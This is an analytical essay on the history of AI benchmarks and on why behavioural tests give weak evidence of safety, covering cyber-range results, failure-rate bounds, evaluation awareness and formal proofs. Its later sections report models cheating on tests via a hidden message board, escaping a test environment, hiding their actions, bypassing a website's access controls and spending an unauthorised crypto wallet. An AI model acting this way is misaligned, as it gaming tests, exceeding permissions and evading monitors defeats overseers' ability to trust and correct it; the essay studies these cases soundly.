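Expert systems failed differently, because some did work. They could interpret chemical measurements or determine which loans a bank's customer qualified for, but a missing rule could produce nonsense. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because it had no rule that men cannot have such diseases. By 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank, a leading researcher on language, were warning the public that the technology was fifteen years old and its intelligence limited. Companies had promised far more, and the market collapsed later in the decade. "'AI' became a dirty word, because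 of overhyping", said John Makhoul, who built speech recognisers at the Massachusetts firm BBN.

The collapse was mostly in AI's reputation. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* reports that attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, but finds no sign that universities dropped their AI courses. Businesses kept encoding their procedures as rules during the 1990s and called the result "business logic". Buyers had lost faith in the people who described the technology, so funders who wanted to keep paying for AI needed evidence that did not depend on those people.

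### The common task method

Koch and Peterson trace DARPA's use of scored competitions back to Allen Sears, a programme manager who had a small budget for speech recognition in 1985 and wanted to see at once what it bought. Charles Wayne, who came to DARPA from the National Security Agency, developed the idea into a lasting programme. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) reworks Pierce's insult to call evaluation a "glamour-and-deceit-proof idea". According to Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time.

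In a scored competition, the funder sets a task, a body of data and a scoring rule. DARPA's task was to transcribe spoken requests about ships and ports, drawn from a vocabulary of 991 words. BBN composed about 2,800 sentences, and Texas Instruments recorded volunteers reading them. Entrants received some of the recordings to train their systems. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) withheld others and released a selection of them shortly before each meeting. The entrants ran their systems on these recordings, and after the first round they all scored the output with software from NBS. At the meetings they explained their methods, so that the losers could copy the winner. The Linguistic Data Consortium distributes the specifications of the tests from 1987 to 1992, along with sample outputs, so an outsider can check the scoring.

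Shared data mattered because the scores researchers reported on their own data could be worthless. In the early 1960s, W. H. Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how they used these to check a method whose inventors had reported 78.4 per cent accuracy. It scored 19.6 per cent on the new characters. One of the inventors then trained the method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten. This is probably the first recorded case of holding back test data, which prevents a program from scoring well by simply storing the answers.

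DARPA's measure, the word error rate, compares a system's output with what the speaker said. It counts words that the system replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I), and divides the total by the number of words spoken, N:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose someone says "show the fastest ship in the Bering Strait", and the system prints "show fastest ships in the Bering Strait now". It has made one deletion (the first "the"), one substitution ("ships" for "ship") and one insertion ("now"). The error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 8, or 37.5 per cent. Because six of the eight spoken words came out right, a company could truthfully advertise "75 per cent correct", but that figure ignores the insertion. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988), the NBS account of the tests, gives figures typical of the best results in October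 1987: 2.5 per cent substitutions, 1.5 per cent deletions and 2.5 per cent insertions, for a total of 6.5 per cent.

### The speech tests of 1987 and 1988

In Koch and Peterson's account, the first contest, in 1987, matched a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical one from BBN. The statistical system won narrowly, to general surprise. A year later, when five more teams competed, it won decisively. Records from the time support the outcome, but the events they describe are less clear-cut.

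BBN's system used hidden Markov models. Such a model treats a word as a chain of hidden states, which correspond roughly to its successive sounds. Each state has a probability of producing each kind of short acoustic snapshot and a probability of giving way to the next state. BBN's program sorted the sound into 256 kinds, a hundred times a second, and estimated the probabilities from recordings with transcripts. To recognise a new recording, it searched for the words that maximise

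P(words) × P(sounds given those words).

A recording might fit "fort" slightly better than "port", with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.002, but "port" might be more likely at that place in the sentence, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each word, which gives 0.0003 for "fort" and 0.0008 for "port", so it prints "port". The probability of a word at a given place in the sentence comes from a grammar. In most of the tests, this was a list of which words could follow which, and it cut the choice at each point from nearly 1,000 words to about 60.

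Carnegie Mellon's system, ANGEL, first labelled the sounds and then looked for words that matched. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of its March workshop, describes how ANGEL's designers used more than 150 pronunciation rules to build the system's dictionary. ANGEL and BBN's system differed in how much they relied on data, but ANGEL also used probabilities to score its candidates, and BBN's researchers had experimented with pronunciation rules too.

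The March 1987 test could not show whether BBN's system or Carnegie Mellon's ANGEL was better. DARPA's proceedings call it a dress rehearsal. BBN had trained its system on 600 sentences from each of the four people who spoke in its test, whereas ANGEL had to recognise ten speakers it had not been trained on, reading different sentences. Carnegie Mellon also reported its results about a month later. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) adds that each team could use its own scoring software, and that some of the grammars had been fitted to a set of sentences that included the test sentences.

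Later rounds were stricter. BBN's results appear in its final report to DARPA, Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989), in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*:

| Test | Sentences and speakers | Word error rate, word-pair grammar | Word error rate, no grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1987 | 100 sentences, 4 speakers | 10.1% | 35% |
| October 1987 | 200 sentences, 8 speakers | 7.5% | 32% |
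| June 1988 | 300 sentences, 12 speakers | 3.4% | 16.2% |

The October figures probably understate the progress, because NBS had deliberately included 40 sentences that had caused errors in March.

In October both teams processed the same 100 sentences, among others. Pallett also gives figures typical of that round's worst results, without naming the system. With no grammar, it got only 20 per cent of the words right and added so many extra words that its error rate was about 154 per cent. BBN's error rate without a grammar averaged 32 per cent, so the figures probably belong to Carnegie Mellon, the only other entrant. Strangers' voices are harder to recognise, but Schwartz and colleagues estimated that they only double or triple the errors, which would not explain the whole gap. If the figures are Carnegie Mellon's, BBN's statistical system was already far ahead in 1987.

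By the following spring Carnegie Mellon had also switched to hidden Markov models, with a new system called SPHINX. It could recognise speech from people it had not been trained on, and *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, 1990) reports 94 per cent word accuracy with a grammar as permissive as the word-pair one. Part of the improvement came from following the advice of a rival, BBN. BBN had been surprised to find that its own system did best with a single pronunciation for each word, because the statistics already captured how speakers vary. SPHINX improved "dramatically" when Carnegie Mellon removed the alternative pronunciations.

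Sears, a DARPA manager, could now also find out how well a system worked by talking to it. In September 1987 he, Pallett and a third visitor each read 30 sentences to BBN's machine. It made errors on 4.4 per cent of Sears's words and 12 per cent of the third visitor's.

### What the scores settled

Linguists had long argued that a machine must know a good deal about language and the world to make sense of speech. A favourite example was the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", which only someone who has heard of fruit flies can parse correctly. Makhoul recalled that people who held this view saw hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering". With the tests, DARPA could compare systems by their mistakes without deciding whether understanding requires such knowledge. The statistical systems made fewer mistakes, and by about 1992 such methods were standard in language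 processing. Linguists could still argue that understanding requires knowledge, but that was no longer a good reason to fund a rule-based recogniser.

The scores let people see gains they could not otherwise have judged, but the contests did not produce the technology. IBM had developed speech recognition with hidden Markov models since the 1970s, without DARPA's tests and without calling it AI. Cheaper computing explains some of the later gains. BBN halved its errors between October 1987 and June 1988 after it moved its programs from Lisp machines to workstations that ran them about ten times faster. The extra speed let the team include more information about the sound and try many more settings.

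Researchers complained at first, and one compared the regime to "being in first grade again". But Orr and Kang report that laboratories soon began testing their own systems every hour, and that some joined the contests without DARPA money. A numerical target lets a team find out quickly whether a change helps, and many small improvements add up.

Hidden Markov models won the early competitions, and neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. DARPA had introduced scoring because it distrusted the promises of AI researchers, most of whom worked with symbols, and it would have funded rule-based systems if they had scored better. The standard of evidence that later favoured neural networks was therefore in place 25 years before they benefited from it.

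### ImageNet

The method spread from speech to text retrieval and computer vision, and companies began to sponsor contests too. The best known used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. Its creators had paid online workers, often less than the minimum wage, to label them. Programs had to assign each picture to one of 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the program's top five guesses. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, had an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up, which used other methods.

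Koch and Peterson stress that little of this was new in theory. AlexNet had nearly the same design as a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, but it was far larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics processors, chips designed for video games. AlexNet did not answer the old objection about convexity, but it made about two-fifths fewer errors than its nearest rival, and most researchers found that more persuasive. In Koch and Peterson's counts, the number of papers on neural networks rises sharply from 2013, while the numbers for other approaches stay roughly flat, even though the field was growing fast.

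### What the scores left out

A program can win a competition on accuracy and still not be worth using. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a program that could predict customers' film ratings 10 per cent better than its own. The winning entry of 2009 combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it, because the gain did not justify the engineering work, and the company had meanwhile started streaming films and could see what people watched.

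Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a reader could see which method learned most from little data. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced these curves. Older theories of learning also considered more than accuracy. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined successful learning as reaching a low error rate, with high probability, from a limited number of examples and in a reasonable computing time. Vladimir Vapnik's theory, which lay behind the support vector machine, tied good predictions to simple models. Large neural networks meet neither standard, yet often predict better as they grow.

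Explanation suffered most when scores replaced expert judgement. A person can follow a small decision tree from question to answer, but nobody can do the same with a neural network of 60 million weights. Even designers stopped expecting to know why their methods worked. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, ended a 2020 paper on some improvements to it by attributing their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". He was joking, but he had no other explanation, and the scores were enough to get the improvements adopted.

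Between 1987 and 2012 researchers competed on scores and still developed Bayesian networks, decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks side by side, so benchmarks alone did not cause the later shift to neural networks. Koch and Peterson say the variety lasted because reviewers still valued theory and clarity, and because no method was far ahead with the data and computers of the time. Once larger networks reliably scored higher, the companies that owned the data and the computers could make progress by spending more, and researchers who wanted publishable results had little reason to start from any other method.

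### For and against benchmarks

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that benchmarks worked even though they shouldn't have. He concedes nearly every complaint about them, including that they encourage narrow goals and gaming. He also agrees that researchers broke the statisticians' main rule, which is to lock the test data away, by putting it on the internet, where anyone could tune a program against it for years.

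His explanation is that model rankings hold up better across datasets than accuracy scores do. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image datasets. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web pictures, making it as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they retrained the main designs of the period on it, the designs ranked in the same order. But their accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets were similar.

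This is a good defence of benchmarks as a way to choose between methods, which is what DARPA wanted them for. It is a weaker defence of using them to judge safety claims. A ranking is enough for a bank choosing the better of two loan programs, but a regulator who wants wrongful refusals to stay below 1 per cent needs a figure that will still hold when the applicants change.

Hardt also thinks that language models have made the rankings themselves less reliable. These models train on much of the internet, so one may outscore another only because it has seen more material like the test. He suggests giving every model the same practice data before comparing them. Combining many tasks into one table creates a second problem. Suppose a table adds up each model's places, with the lowest total winning, and model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B has 2 + 2 + 1 =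 5, so A leads. Then two weaker models enter, finishing behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's total becomes 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 while B's stays at 5, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

Orr and Kang object to competition itself. They argue that people learn from leaderboards to treat a higher score as progress, regardless of what the score leaves out, and that companies then use the score as advertising. They welcome attempts to measure bias or energy use, but doubt that turning these into further contests would help. That worry is reasonable, but speech research before 1987 had no such contest and, by Pierce's account, relied on glamour and deceit instead.

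Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ideas often turn out to be useful for something their inventors never intended, as graphics processors did, but that a field that rewards only high scores abandons ideas that score badly before those uses are found. The paper's examples include the LSTM, a type of network for sequences that attracted little notice after 1997 and later powered voice assistants.

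An obvious objection is that all of these ideas survived. The paper concedes that nobody can identify the ideas that were lost, and compares the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will matter. The analogy justifies spending some money on unfashionable work, but it cannot show how much benchmarks have harmed the field, because the high price of computing and the interests of large companies would also narrow research.

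Lotfi and colleagues also argue that success with capabilities does not predict success with safety. Whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is asking, but people must first agree on what it means for a system to be safe or aligned with human values. The contrast is real, though speech recognition also required agreement about what to count as an error. In 1987 NBS counted it as an error when a system confused two words that sound the same. From June 1988 it stopped counting these confusions if the system had no grammar, since the sound alone could not tell the words apart. Researchers also debated whether a missing "the" should matter when the meaning was clear, and NBS continued to count it. They could settle these questions at a meeting because they had a recording and a transcript and broadly agreed on what a good transcript was. A claim about how often a sensor reports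 wrongly can be handled in the same way. For a claim that a model shares its users' values, the users would still have to reach most of that agreement before anyone could score the model.

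## Behavioural tests as evidence of safety

DARPA used scored tests to find out which speech recogniser made fewer mistakes. In 1987, a good result meant that a machine had transcribed a sentence correctly, which anyone could check against the recording. Developers and governments now use similar tests to decide whether an AI system is safe to release, but safety is harder to judge from a score because a good result often means only that nothing bad happened during the test.

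Such behavioural tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Breaking into a computer network once shows that a model can do it, but a failure may be due to bad luck or poor tools rather than a lack of ability, and the score is the same in each case.

### What a success proves

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation founded in 2023, measures how well models can attack computer networks. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can take one over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model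 completed 22 steps on average.

Three successes showed that the model could complete the range, but a shorter test might easily have missed them. If the true success rate was 30 per cent, the chance of three attempts all failing would be 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. A tester who stopped after three failures would have reported that no model could complete the range.

By December the institute had results from a harder network, Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that this range had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network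 in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Twelve runs are enough for a claim of this kind. If a model's true success rate is s, it succeeds 12 times in a row with probability s¹², which is below 5 per cent if s is below 0.78. The institute can therefore be 95 per cent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra takes over this network at least 78 per cent of the time.

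The claim holds only for the conditions of the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main ones: no security team was watching the network, OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The error weakens the claim most, because it spared the model some of the attacker's work. The safeguards were off deliberately, because the AI Security Institute wanted to know what the model could do without them. The abstract of the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in the public version.

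Testers also have to check that a model passed a test by using the skill being tested. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in spring 2026 a group of OpenAI's models that were supposed to be answering cybersecurity questions set up a message board inside the company's systems and used it to exchange ways of cheating. Staff did not notice for weeks. Anyone who had looked only at the answers would have credited the models with skills they had not used. The models did show a different skill when they broke out of the test environment and reached the internet.

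### Capability and propensity

Testers measure a model's capability (what it can do) and its propensity (what it tends to do) in nearly opposite ways. In a capability test, they give the model good tools and repeated attempts, and switch off anything that might make it refuse. In a propensity test, they leave the safeguards on, set up a situation in which the model could do harm, and count how often it does.

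The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it couldn't do the harm even if it tried. A developer can make this argument about a weak model without knowing how it tends to behave, but not once a test shows that the model has the capability. OpenAI has a capability threshold called "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary tests, it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level. This wording treats the ability as present until tests give good reason to think otherwise, which suits lopsided evidence. Constantin reports that OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and that the institute considers its own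 results consistent with that rating for both models.

A developer in this position has to argue that the model won't cause the harm, or that other safeguards will prevent it. In one test of the first claim, OpenAI gave its models requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, worded to get around their rules. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of them, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent. DARPA would have recognised this fall in the failure rate as progress.

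The refusal rate alone is not enough to predict how often a determined attacker would succeed, because an attacker can keep asking. If each request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 requests would have about an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.915²⁰) of succeeding at least once. This figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky.

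### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose the bank from the loan example puts a chatbot on its website and most wants to stop the chatbot from telling one customer another customer's balance. Testers hold 3,000 conversations with it and find no leak. They want to know how high the true leak rate could still be.

If the chatbot leaks with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. As p rises, a clean record becomes less and less likely. By convention, testers set the limit where it would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

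(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For the bank's 3,000 trials, that is one in a thousand. A million real conversations could still produce about 1,000 leaks, or none, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. The same rule gave the 1 per cent bound for the sensor device after 300 correct readings.

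To lower the bound to one leak in a million, the testers would need three million clean conversations. A single leak among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1,600 in a million. If the bank then fixed the fault, it would have a new chatbot with no test record, so strictly speaking the count would start again.

Three million conversations may be affordable. If each takes ten seconds and the bank runs a thousand at a time, they take a little over eight hours. Tests of agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, take longer and cost far more. Constantin gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's takeovers of Zero Energy. At that rate, 3,000 attempts would cost about half a million dollars and, run one after another, take more than five years. The institute needed 12 runs to show that the model could attack the network. Showing that a model almost never does something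 comparable would take 250 times as many, just to get the bound down to one in a thousand.

### The limit that Butler and Finelli found

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before they faced it with language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test whether such software met a typical requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. With one copy of the system running, the first failure would take about ten billion hours to appear, or more than 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years. A flight computer handles perhaps ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so to meet the requirement it could get only about three inputs wrong in every quadrillion (10¹⁵).

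They then examined two ways around the problem. One is to keep testing and fixing a program, plot how fast its failures decline, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

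The other way is redundancy. Several teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. But that estimate depends on independence, and programmers who work separately can still get the same hard case wrong. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

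Testing cannot establish that the versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions were independent would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of about a thousand.

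The same problem can arise when developers use one AI model to check another, as they often do. The bank's testers would have to do this, since a person who spent one minute on each of three million conversations would need about 28 working years. If the chatbot leaks once in a thousand conversations and a second model misses one leak in a thousand, multiplying the rates gives one undetected leak in a million conversations, assuming the models' errors are independent. Two models that learned from similar text may well have the same blind spots, which would make that estimate no more reliable than the one for the redundant aircraft programs.

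Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept much weaker requirements or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. Other specialists broadly agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

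Their result leaves considerable room for testing. A bank may be able to tolerate one rude answer in 10,000, and 30,000 conversations without one would support the claim that the rate is no higher. Butler and Finelli also calculated that if a system receives only one input a month, and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to meet even the aircraft standard. They set such cases aside because flight computers receive inputs far more often. Some uses of language models are closer to these cases, since testers can run more conversations in a night than a small business has in a year. But all these calculations depend on the trials being independent and resembling real use, and on the system behaving the same way under test.

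### Repeated trials and clustered failures

A tester who holds 3,000 conversations seldom writes 3,000 different scripts. Suppose the bank's testers wrote 100 scripts and ran each 30 times. If the chatbot's behaviour depends almost entirely on the script, the repeat runs add little evidence, and the upper bound on the leak rate is closer to 3/100 than to 3/3,000. A bound of 3/100 would allow up to 30,000 leaks in a million conversations.

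*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gives some idea of how strongly failures cluster. The benchmark tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question several times. The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When one correct answer in four tries was enough, they scored 100 per cent. When they had to be right on every try at every variant in a family, their average fell to 85.8 per cent.

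The three figures describe the same models and questions. The most generous rule is fair for a claim about capability, since a single success shows that the model has the ability. A safety claim needs the strictest rule, because the bank's customers will not ask four times and keep the best answer.

The strict figure is also higher than it would be if errors were independent. Four tries at each of four variants make 16 answers. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get all 16 right in only 0.97¹⁶, or 61 per cent, of families. The leading models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families that they often get wrong, while they always get many others right. Kelly and colleagues found that 73 per cent of wrong answers were on questions of visual perception. This is partly good news for the bank, because a fault that recurs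 in one kind of conversation is easier to find and fix. But if the testers leave out that kind of conversation, they will not find the fault however often they repeat the others.

The message board that OpenAI's models used is a more extreme case. When models can leave notes in one run for the next, the runs are not independent, so a thousand of them may amount to little more than one long run.

### Test questions and real use

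Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means that the failure rate on the exam is not the rate ordinary users will meet. The bank's test has the opposite problem, understating the failure rate, if its scripts are politer and better spelled than its customers' messages. The 3/n bound then holds only for conversations like the scripts, just as the sensor test covered only readings below 7. A determined attacker looks for conversations that fail, so there is no typical conversation to sample.

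A related problem is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is named for. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. Mathematics makes up 41 per cent of the exam, and most of the rest is science and computing, so someone who wants help with customer service learns almost nothing from a model's score.

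Safety tests can mislead in the same way, and the results that the security company Irregular published for GPT-6 Astra are worth a close look. One of its tests, FrontierCyber, asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Level of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
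| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model is clearly better, and benchmarks are good at showing this. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Chance may explain some of this if there were only a few challenges at each level. The company's difficulty ratings may also not match how hard the challenges are for a model.

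Because the levels are not in order of difficulty, we can infer little from the zero in the last row beyond how the model did on those particular challenges. If difficulty rose steadily, the zero would suggest a limit to the model's ability, and a developer might argue that the model is not yet capable of the most serious attacks. GPT-6 Astra also took over Zero Energy in every run that finished. Both tests measure what people loosely call cyber capability, but a developer who had seen only the elite result would have had a very different impression of the model.

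### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI testing, and tests often contain giveaways, such as a company with no history or a password left in plain view. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results may not show how it behaves in use. This is a problem whatever the reason for the change, even if the model has no plan. The problem does not arise for a flight computer, which runs the same program in the laboratory and in the air, and it did not arise for the speech recognisers of 1987, which could not distinguish test sentences from real ones.

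The effect on the bank's test is easy to calculate. Suppose the chatbot recognises a share a of the test conversations as tests and never leaks in those. In the others it leaks at the rate r, which is also its rate with real customers. The testers will then see leaks at the rate (1 − a)r. After n clean conversations, they can say only that

r ≤ 3 / (n(1 − a)).

If a is zero, the bound is the same as before, one in a thousand for 3,000 conversations. If the chatbot spots 90 per cent of the tests, the bound rises to one in a hundred, or 10,000 leaks in a million conversations. If it spots all of them, there is no bound, and more testing won't help. This is the arithmetic behind Seth and Sankarapu's argument about hidden objectives. The testers don't know a. They can make their scripts more realistic, replay old conversations with real customers, or look inside the model for signs of recognition,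 but they can only estimate a with these methods.

A model that recognises a test can also seem more dangerous than it is. It might attack a network because the exercise is plainly artificial, leading testers to overestimate how often it would attack a real one. In a capability test, a model that performs below its best will seem weaker than it is. Success in such a test is better evidence than failure, because a model cannot fake taking over a network if testers check how it was done.

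Some evidence suggests that present systems take account of the people who watch them. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) describes a report in which OpenAI said that agents it was testing had broken into its systems and that some had tried to hide what they were doing. Others cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspects that training was responsible. During training, a scoring program rewards successful answers, and if it fails to detect cheating, it rewards that too. A model trained this way will cheat more in the ways the program fails to detect, and a similar test would probably miss them too.

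Many testers have also relied on the reasoning that models write down as they work, but this record is becoming less useful as models do more reasoning without writing it down.

### Incidents as a check on the tests

A system's behaviour outside planned tests can show whether the tests missed something. In September 2026 OpenAI began to publish reports of misbehaviour by its models, under its own rules, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It published six at first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June.

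In one case, an internal model working on a research task requested data from a government website, which blocked the request. The model then bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning. A second model graded the work and marked some of the resulting answers wrong and others right, so it was not a reliable check. In another case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent some of the money to complete its task. This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

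These cases prove that the behaviour happens, just as Zero Energy proves a capability. They do not show how often it happens, because that requires knowing the number of runs in which the behaviour could have occurred, which a list of incidents does not include. Several cases arose while OpenAI was training or testing its models, so these are better evidence about its supervision than about what its customers have encountered.

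Delays in detection also matter. All four incidents that OpenAI added in October had occurred in June, and the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. A count at the end of June would have shown a much cleaner record. If monitors catch only a share d of failures, n uses with no detected failure bound the failure rate at 3/(nd). For a million uses, the bound is three in a million if detection is perfect and 30 in a million if the monitors catch one failure in ten. The value of d is as hard to find out as the chatbot's a.

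*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that scores cases for overreach and deception, infers that routine monitoring could have caught all 25 cases in which the agent both went beyond its task and did something to avoid detection. The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence in any of them. This offers some reassurance, and the inference holds for the listed cases, but an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be on the list.

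Searching real conversations is a direct way to check how a model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for points where the user's mood worsened, and then check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain misbehaviour. The method avoids the problem of unrealistic scripts, and there is no test for the model to recognise. However, it will tend to miss harm that leaves the user content, such as telling a customer a neighbour's bank balance.

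### Why developers test anyway

The practical case for behavioural tests is that no other method yet works on a whole frontier system, meaning one of the most capable models together with its tools and safeguards. Testers only need to run the system, not understand it, so outsiders can test a model even when the developer keeps its weights secret. The AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. By contrast, the nearest thing to a full proof about a transformer is still the kind Gross and colleagues produced for a network that picks the largest of four numbers.

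Tests also change what developers do, because a company that has to decide this month can't wait ten years for a proof. OpenAI stepped up its checks on safeguards and security after the early results for GPT-6 Astra, before anyone had established that the model was dangerous.

This is a sound reason to run the tests, but it doesn't make a clean result any stronger. If 3,000 clean conversations are consistent with a leak rate of one in a thousand, that remains true whether or not the bank has a better method. The sensible response is to rely less on the test. The bank could restrict the chatbot's access so that it can read only the logged-in customer's account. If the access control works, the chatbot cannot leak another customer's balance, however it behaves. The access control is a short piece of ordinary software with a precise job, so the bank can check it by other means as well as testing.

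## Formal proofs about software

The bank's access control is small enough for formal verification. A machine-checked proof that it meets its specification would cover every input, including those no tester would think of. For decades such proofs were so expensive that few people wanted one, and computer scientists argued about whether they deserved any trust. Language models now write these proofs cheaply, but people still have to decide what to prove, which is harder.

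### A three-line program

Suppose the chatbot has to call this program whenever it wants a balance:

```
answer := "refused"
if requested = customer then
    answer := balance[requested]
```

The symbol := stores a value under a name. The login page has stored an account number as *customer*, and the chatbot supplies another as *requested*. The specification's precondition, which must hold before the program starts, is that *customer* is the logged-in person's account number. Its postcondition, which must hold when the program finishes, is that *answer* is either "refused" or that person's balance.

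The proof has two cases. If the two account numbers differ, the third line never runs and *answer* is still "refused". If they match, the third line looks up the balance of *customer*, which by the precondition is the logged-in person's account. A bank with a million accounts has a trillion possible pairs of numbers, and these two cases cover them all.

The argument relies on a model of how programs run, in which the lines run in order and nothing else changes the stored values in the meantime. But if two chats share the same memory, the second might overwrite *requested* after the comparison and before the lookup, and the first customer would receive a stranger's balance. This could happen even though the proof is valid, because the proof only covers programs that run as the model assumes.

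The last ingredient is a checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person can check a proof with two cases by hand, but proofs about real software run to hundreds of thousands of lines. In Rocq, Isabelle and Lean, three widely used systems, a small core program does the final check, so a mistake by the proof's author or a bug elsewhere in the system shouldn't lead the system to accept a false theorem.

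### Shared roots with symbolic AI

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces program proof back to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each proved a small program correct in the 1940s. Robert Floyd generalized their method in 1967. The method is needed mainly for loops. If a program adds up a customer's deposits one by one, nobody can check every possible number of deposits separately. Instead, the prover looks for a statement such as "the total equals the sum of the deposits read so far". If this statement is true before the first deposit, and each pass through the loop keeps it true, it is true at the end.

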